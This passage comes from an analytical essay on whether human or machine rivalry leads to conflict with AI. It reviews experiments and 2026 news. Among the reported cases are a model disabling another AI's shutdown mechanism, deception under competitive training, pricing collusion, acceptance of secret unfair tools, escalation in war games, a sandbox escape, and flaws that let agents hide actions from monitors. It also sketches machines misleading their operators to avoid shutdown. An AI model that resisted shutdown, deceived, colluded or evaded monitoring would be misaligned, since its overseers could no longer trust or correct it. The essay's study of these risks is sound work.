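It also suggests that the agents cared about more than their own tasks. OpenAI had not told them to help each other, and one of them pointed this out in its reasoning. They might have helped because they expected help in return, but METR saw very little explicit trading and no sign of agents taking from the group without contributing. Some of them seem to have aimed to be useful to other agents, though nobody had given them that aim.

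Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a controlled experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In it, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which real business prompts hardly ever do. But Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz work, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

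The behaviour depended on a friendly history, which suggests imitation, because human writing often depicts people protecting their friends from the authorities. It could also reflect a lasting aim. Both explanations could be true, since a model might acquire a stable preference by copying people.

Protecting another machine from shutdown is closest to self-defence in the grid example, except that the machine isn't protecting itself. It need not dislike the engineers. It could disable the switch out of something like friendship, and people would still be unable to turn off a machine they had good reason to stop.

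## Evidence on whether competition makes machines hostile

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no opponent to beat, so their attack is little evidence on whether rivalry makes machines hostile. If it does, machines with rivals should behave worse than machines without them. It also matters whether machines with rivals harm only their opponents or also bystanders and their own operators.

### Robots and apples

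In the mid-1990s Luc Steels, who later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, built an arena in Brussels where robots had to compete for energy. He describes the experiment in the magazine Cabinet. Lamps inside boxes drained power from a charging station, and a robot could put out a lamp for a while by pushing its box. A robot couldn't survive alone, so two had to take turns, one pushing boxes while the other recharged. A simple rule made each robot work harder if it had found too little energy at the station and less hard if it had found plenty.

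At first the two robots shared the work about equally. Then one began to do half as much as the other, and the harder-working robot came close to collapse. Steels traces this to chance. If the first robot happens to push badly, the second finds less energy and works harder next time. The first then finds more energy and works less, which makes the second work harder still. The robot that worked less had no motive against its rival, because nothing in its rule referred to the other machine, though an onlooker might have called it a bully.

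In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Gathering, a game built at DeepMind in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either agent can fire a beam at the other. Hits earn no points, but two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when removal lasted longer.

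Suppose an orchard grows 10 apples a minute and one agent can pick at most 8. Two agents that share get 5 each, so an agent that shoots its rival and removes it for a minute gains 3 apples. If the orchard grows 100 apples a minute, each agent can pick 8 whether or not the other is there, and shooting only takes time away from picking. A spiteful agent would have kept shooting in the rich orchard, but the trained agents mostly didn't, which suggests that they attacked to get apples.

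In *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*, Loukides replied that the experiment shows nothing, because an AI will naturally fire a laser in a game that allows it. He is right that shooting alone is no evidence of ill will. But every version of the game allowed the laser, so the rules don't explain why the agents fired it more when apples were scarce.

Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Their explanation is that larger networks more easily learn the harder skill in each game, which is aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack.

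### When smarter groups do worse

Scarcity can cause trouble even among machines that cannot attack. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with room for one to six of them. If there was room for everyone who tried, those agents gained a point and the agents that held back lost one. If too many tried, the agents that held back gained the point instead.

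Johnson compared increasingly sophisticated populations, from identical agents that couldn't learn to agents that ran different small language models, learned from past results, and could sense and join groups of similar agents. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the sophisticated populations overloaded it more often than the simplest one did. When it had room for more than about 60% of them, the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it and did better than the simple agents. Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two chargers, and more advanced software for seven cars sharing five.

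When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents that each tried at random, with a probability of 1/7, would overload it only about 26% of the time. Johnson's simplest agents chose at random in this way, with odds set to match the capacity. They did well under scarcity partly because their designer knew the capacity.

Johnson calls the groups "tribes" and compares them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*, but he programmed the rules by which agents joined and left them. The groups also reduced overload when room was scarce, by about 12 percentage points when there was room for two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that machines form hostile tribes by themselves. People could still get hurt as a side effect. In one of Johnson's examples, monitors and ventilators in a hospital ward crowd a wireless channel and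 an alert gets lost.

His language models were tiny by current standards. He cites work by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did even worse at the same game. But *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that newer models coordinated well in two-player games. It compared their results with the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a single round of the trading game described earlier, that outcome is both machines cheating. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of game and GPT-5.6 Luna in four. However, the players were copies of the same model, which may make it easier for each to guess what the other will do. The researchers also left these two models out of the larger team games because of the cost.

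How a model was trained and what people tell it to do also affect whether it cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models, which played competitive games similarly but differed in games that rewarded cooperation. In the cooperative games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 71 on average, Gemini 3 Pro 56 and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro 36. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), researchers asked models for either selfish or public-spirited strategies. When most strategies were selfish, GPT's groups scored almost as low as the rules of a public goods game allowed. The game was the same for both kinds of strategy, so the difference came from the aim people had assigned.

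### Competing for customers and voters

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies competition that could harm humans. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. A second method also trained it to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

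The table gives the results of the second method. A message counts as deceptive if another AI model judged that it misdescribed the product or spread disinformation.

| Contest | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
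| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But most messages were still honest, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

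The percentages in El and Zou's abstract sound more alarming than the underlying results. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first result is for Llama and the second is for Qwen trained with a different method.

The gains seem to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. The harms depended more on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. False sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

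The main difficulty is telling whether competition caused the deception, because El and Zou compared each trained model only with the same model before training. A seller with no competitors also earns more if a false claim persuades people to buy, so training a monopolist's model to sell might have produced just as many lies. Either way, the model would be deceiving customers to make sales, which wouldn't work if they checked its claims and punished false ones. El and Zou suggest that training with real users might reduce the problem for this reason.

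### Rivals that stop competing

Customers can also suffer because machines compete too little. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues on whether pricing agents charge above-competitive prices without being told to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would charge $1.93. Agents told only to maximize profit charged $1.67 on average, more than 40% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

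It isn't clear how easily instructions could prevent this. In the same study, agents told to avoid collusion charged even more ($1.90) and made less profit than without the instruction. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that telling agents not to collude lowered prices substantially. It also found that patient agents kept prices higher than short-sighted ones, presumably because an agent that cares about later profits loses more from a price war.

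These markets harm the simulated buyers, who would be better off if the sellers competed harder. The studies therefore don't support the idea that rivalry between machines makes them treat people badly. They fit Hendrycks's worry about machines cooperating with one another at people's expense, although here the only aim was profit.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose an unfair advantage. They offered language models a private message channel or a secret strategic hint in two games, and told them that the tool was unfair to the other players. One was a card game about bluffing. In the other, players gathered apples, kept a river clean and could freeze one another. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but often accepted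 when the offer left out "unfair" and similar language.

Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximize points and survival. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hint 14% of the time instead of 100%, but still always accepted the message channel. Open models that had always accepted both tools continued to do so. The explicit order to win therefore partly explains why some models accepted the tools, but most accepted them without it. The games still had scores and opponents, so the models may have inferred that they were supposed to win. When four of the open models played the games, the agents left out of the alliances lost, and no humans took part.

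### Playing the leader of a country

War games give models much more violent options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

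| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one. In 95% of the games, both sides also engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force, which doesn't involve using a weapon.

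The models were playing leaders of states, so the role gave them an enemy and called for much of the aggression. A model that launches a strike in this game may be playing the tough president the user seems to want. But the role didn't require every choice. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model picked any of them, even when it was losing.

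The models also deceived each other. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. This difference fits the view that the situation causes conflict, because a player about to lose for good has little reason to hold back. However, Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

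Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, studied single decisions instead of games between models. He told GPT-4o mini that it led a nuclear-armed country and asked how willing it was, from 0 to 100, to order a military intervention. He used five scenarios and varied seven facts, such as the expected number of deaths, which gave 640 versions. Across 64,000 runs, the average answer was 34.9, and 20.8% of answers were above 50. Strong public support at home raised the answer by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. High civilian casualties lowered it by only about 6.

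Chupilkin then gave one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, to four other models. GPT-4o's average score for willingness to invade was 2.1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39.1. All the models had the same role and rival, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. These are older models, and the exact scores may not apply to current ones.

The same scenario also tested the argument that a closing window of opportunity leads to war. Telling the models that their chance to attack would soon disappear raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 19 points but made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini's. In both Payne's and Chupilkin's experiments, the people at risk were imaginary citizens and soldiers, mostly on the other side. Neither experiment tested whether a model would act against the country it was leading or refuse an order from the researchers to stop.

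### People outside the contest

None of these studies shows competition giving a machine a lasting aim of acting against humans in general. The machines deceived or attacked rivals, and sometimes misled or overcharged the people whose money or votes they were competing for. When researchers changed the number of apples, the deadline or the instructions, the behaviour often changed too, which is what we would expect if the machines were harming others as a means to something else. But the researchers didn't test how the machines treated anyone else after the contest, so the studies are only weak evidence that competition can't produce a lasting aim.

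Nobody in these studies trained the same model with and without rivals and then tested how it treated people outside the contest. El and Zou's sales task would be a good starting point. Researchers could train one copy of a model to win customers from a competing seller and another to sell the same products with no competitor. Both copies would need equally hard tasks and similar total rewards, so that the presence of a rival was the main difference. If both lied to customers equally often, the cause would be the reward for selling.

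Next, the researchers could give each copy an unrelated job with no rivals, such as scheduling hospital appointments, and check whether it deceives patients and whether it stops when its operator tells it to. To test for spite, they could offer it the chance to give up 1 point to make a bystander lose 4. If the copy trained with rivals accepted more often than the other copy, competition would have produced a preference for harming others that extended beyond its opponents. The result is hard to predict, because models trained to write insecure code went on to express hostility on unrelated subjects.

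Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In the recent tests, models failed to comply with requests to stop in roughly 1% to 4% of cases. If training with rivals raised the failure rate from 1% to 3%, researchers would need nearly 800 tests of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to train several pairs of copies, because two copies of a model can turn out differently by chance. To find out whether any hostility would last, they could then retrain the copies on ordinary cooperative work and repeat the tests.

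## Whether human rivalry is enough to bring about conflict with machines

Until someone runs such an experiment, we can judge whether rivalry is enough by listing everything that would have to happen between a human quarrel and a war with machines. Rivalry is sufficient only if it would cause all of it once machines are capable enough.

### From a quarrel to a war with machines

| What has to happen | What rivalry contributes | What else it takes |
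|---|---|---|
| Rivals build machines that are adversarial or poorly tested | A reason to want machines that win, and to want them soon | Very little |
| The machines act with less human involvement | A disadvantage for anyone who waits for a human decision | Machines that can do the work alone |
| The machines' aims set them against people in general | Particular enemies | A training error, a goal that people obstruct, or copying that nobody controls |
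| People can't stop the machines | Fear of being the first to switch off | Machines that resist, or rivals who can't agree to stop together |
| The machines can do serious harm | Weapons, and control of things people need | Progress in what machines can do |

Rivalry largely explains why armies and companies would build such machines and let them act on their own. But as with Skynet, it doesn't explain why the machines would turn on everyone, so something else has to go wrong first.

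People who are rushing are less likely to notice when a machine has learned the wrong aim. Suppose one weapon system in 1,000 learns in training to treat anyone who interferes with it as an enemy, and each week of testing catches half of the faulty systems that remain. After eight weeks, 1 in 256 of the faulty systems gets through, so the army fields one for every 256,000 systems it builds. If the army stops after four weeks because a rival is making progress, 1 in 16 gets through, so it fields one for every 16,000, or 16 times as many. Rivalry increases the risk in this example but doesn't create it, because if no system ever learned the wrong aim, the army could skip the tests and still field no faulty systems.

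Rivalry can also make people lose control of machines that would obey them, because Warwick's general won't switch off his weapons before the enemy does. But if opposing generals agreed to switch off their weapons at the same moment, obedient machines would stop.

Control can also fail because of ordinary security flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A company rushing to beat competitors will probably miss more of these flaws, but a company with no competitors would still miss some.

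### Competition without weapons

Competition might lead to conflict between humans and machines even if nobody builds a weapon. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort the harms that AI could do to whole societies by who is accountable. They ask whether one group is mainly responsible for the technology and, if so, whether that group expected a major effect on society, foresaw a serious risk, intended harm and acted for a state.

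The answers produce six types of harm:

- harm from technology that no single group is responsible for
- effects that are bigger than the makers expected
- effects that are worse than the makers expected
- harm that the makers foresee and ignore
- weapons made by criminals
- weapons made by states

Only the makers of the weapons set out to hurt anyone.

Critch and Russell use a story about a "production web" to illustrate harm for which no group is responsible. Competing software companies sell a tool that recommends profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and companies that keep employing people fall behind because their products cost more. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they can close deals faster. Eventually the companies in the web supply one another with materials, construction, power, transport and robots,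 and need nothing from companies outside it.

The software pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which it learned to do by copying human executives. At first, the web of automated companies makes most people better off. Later it starts to exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people rely on it for their basic needs and can't stop it. In the worst endings, humanity fights the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence.

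In this story, competition leads people to hand over decisions to machines, puts machines in control of what people need and makes it hard for anyone to slow down. It even seems to provide the motive for conflict, since the software pursues roughly what its owners wanted.

Human rivalry could cause a catastrophe almost by itself, but a conflict with machines would also require machines that disobey, and it isn't clear that competition produces them. If each company's board could still shut down its software, the hard part would be getting every board to do so, just as fishing fleets struggle to agree to stop fishing a sea. People might starve, but as a side effect of competition among humans. This would become a conflict with machines if the software kept running after every board had ordered it to stop. Critch and Russell describe board members who can't tell whether their companies are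 serving humanity or only appeasing it, which suggests that the software no longer does what its owners intend.

### Four cases

Crossing rivalry with obedience gives four cases.

| | Machines do what their makers intend | Machines do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Human groups are rivals | War among humans, with machines as weapons | Conflict with machines, which rivalry makes likelier and more destructive |
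| Human groups are not rivals | No conflict with machines, unless a maker wants to harm everyone | Conflict with machines is still possible |

It is much easier to see why rivals' obedient machines would fight one another than why they would fight humanity. Rivalry would be sufficient only if it led even obedient machines to fight humanity. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners want different things. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome where at least one party could have done better without another doing worse, such as a war or an overfished fishing ground.

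Two experiments show how badly contests between AI models can go. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated countries, and all five models they tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on sharing a lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. The best models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In both experiments, the models harmed other players and shared resources without rebelling against the people who ran the simulations.

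Rivalry over AI could also start a war between countries before any machine was able to fight humanity, even if both countries' machines were perfectly obedient. A country that built superintelligence first might become so strong that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. Suppose a rival expects to end up with 40 points out of 100 if it attacks now, and 10 if it waits and the stronger country takes what it likes. If the stronger country promises it 60 points, the rival will still attack if it thinks the stronger country is more than 40% likely to break the promise. Secrecy makes such a war more likely, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what algorithms it runs.

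A doomsday machine comes closer to showing that rivalry is enough. A government might build a weapon that kills everyone if anybody attacks, hoping never to fire it. If someone did attack, an obedient machine would destroy humanity because of a human quarrel. This is possible, but the government would have to be willing to threaten its own people, even though threatening only the attacker would usually deter just as well. The machine would also be carrying out a human plan, so this would be misuse rather than a revolt.

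Rivalry doesn't seem to be necessary either, because people in a peaceful world could still build a machine with a bad goal. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this, since the agents had no human opponent. But OpenAI was competing with other companies when it ran the test, and the agents did not act against humanity.

Machines could even cause human rivalry without anyone being hostile at first. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, governments use an AI mediator to negotiate treaties. The developer trains the mediator to keep people using it, so it settles small disputes while making the agreements between governments ever more complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines, and wars become more frequent.

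The greatest danger comes when rivals own machines that don't do what their makers intend. Suppose two enemy air-defence systems have each learned to avoid being switched off. Each can exaggerate to its own general how ready the other side is to attack, and both generals will then leave their systems running. The machines would benefit from a rivalry they didn't cause. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. Rivals would struggle to investigate it together because neither would want to show the other its weapons.

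Human rivalry is therefore best seen as a contributing cause of conflict with machines. It leads people to spend less time testing machines, hand decisions over to them and arm them, all of which would make a misaligned system more dangerous.

### Whether rivals can hold back

How much rivalry contributes depends partly on whether people can resist it. Some AI companies slowed down in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security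 concerns*.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, according to the longer Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, although a broker also began recommending them and they joined an MSCI index.

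These pauses show that competition doesn't force companies to train at full speed all the time. They are weaker evidence about what a company would do if caution meant losing. A company with a ten-week lead can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but one with a four-week lead would fall behind. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during the delay. An editor at Semafor, cited by UA.News, thinks slowing down benefits the companies financially because each new model costs so much more than the last.

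The companies say they can't solve the problem alone. In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 30 November several of their leaders asked for limits again. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else will make every company comply. OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would let companies raise it as they proved their safeguards.

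This looks like a commitment problem. A company may prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but still race if it expects the others to. UA.News reports that OpenAI is concerned that careful companies will lose to reckless ones if there are no common rules. A private agreement to slow down might not help, because it could break cartel law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

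The companies might also want rules because rules would hurt their competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford audits that small ones can't. If he is right, the appeals for restraint are partly another form of rivalry. But a rule that companies support out of self-interest could still reduce the danger, just as a safety standard could make flying safer even if an airline supported it because cheaper rivals couldn't meet it.

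By early December, governments had done less than the companies had asked for. Ya Libnan reports no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. Six companies had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president at the time praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

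The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. None of these deadlines had passed when CNA reported this, so the accord was not yet evidence that rivals would keep a promise that required a sacrifice.

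Rivalry between countries has been harder to restrain. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

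After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A rule covering only major actions might prevent a machine from starting a war but allow a drone to choose its own targets once the war had begun. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi as saying more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

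The two governments can agree on this while they compete because neither would gain from a war its own machines started by accident. Slowing the race is harder to agree on because each side might gain by cheating. The events of 2026 suggest that rivals can accept limits that require little sacrifice or that protect both sides, but nobody has yet given up a lead.

### What each view implies for policy

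If the main danger is that people will build machines to fight and hate, arms control is the natural remedy. Critch and Russell note that technical safeguards against criminals could also keep AI weapons from states without strong laboratories, but more capable states need a reason to hold back. They suggest AI could help by finding peace terms that both sides accept, or by letting rivals share control of a powerful system. Arms control would do little about a misaligned system in a civilian laboratory, though it might leave that system fewer weapons to take over.

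If competition selects for hostile machines, people need to keep control over which systems get copied. Limits on self-replication would address programs that spread by themselves. For systems that companies build deliberately, Amodei proposes making companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve the next one. In the earlier example, a greedy variant took about 48 rounds to reach half the population. If every round included such a wait, the waits alone would take about 8 to 12 years. Inspectors would have more time to notice the change, but greedy variants would still have an advantage.

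Critch and Russell's production web could become dangerous as a whole even if no single company's software were faulty, so they want institutions that can monitor how algorithms interact across the economy and check that people could still shut them down. Companies might have to report their use of large amounts of computing power, as they already report their use of money.

If almost any goal is enough to bring a machine into conflict with people, research on alignment matters most. Critch and Russell discuss assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. Suppose a coffee robot assigns an 80% chance that its owner wants coffee, which is worth 1 point, and a 20% chance that coffee would make him ill, which is worth −3 points. If the robot disables its off switch and makes the coffee, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If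 it leaves the switch alone and he uses it only when the coffee would harm him, its expected score is 0.8 points. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to accept shutdown. A robot that was wrongly certain he wanted coffee would have no such reason, so designers still have to get the robot's beliefs about people roughly right.

Alignment research would not prevent a war between the owners of aligned machines. Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They recommend testing systems in groups, because a machine that behaves well alone may still join an arms race or collude with other machines.

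The sceptics' view supports laws against misuse and machines that work on limited tasks without lasting goals. Rivalry would make these rules harder to enforce, since a company may profit from an agent that works for a month without supervision. Governments would have to make companies pay for the harm their agents do, or careful companies would bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

If the situation would cause the conflict, people need institutions that make promises believable. The US-Chinese incident channel could help prevent a country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Hammond and colleagues hope that AI agents will be able to make binding commitments and let others inspect them, but say that much of this work is still theoretical. A country could also build an AI that refuses to help it overpower other countries. Its rivals would then have less reason to attack first, provided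 they could check that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could later train it away.
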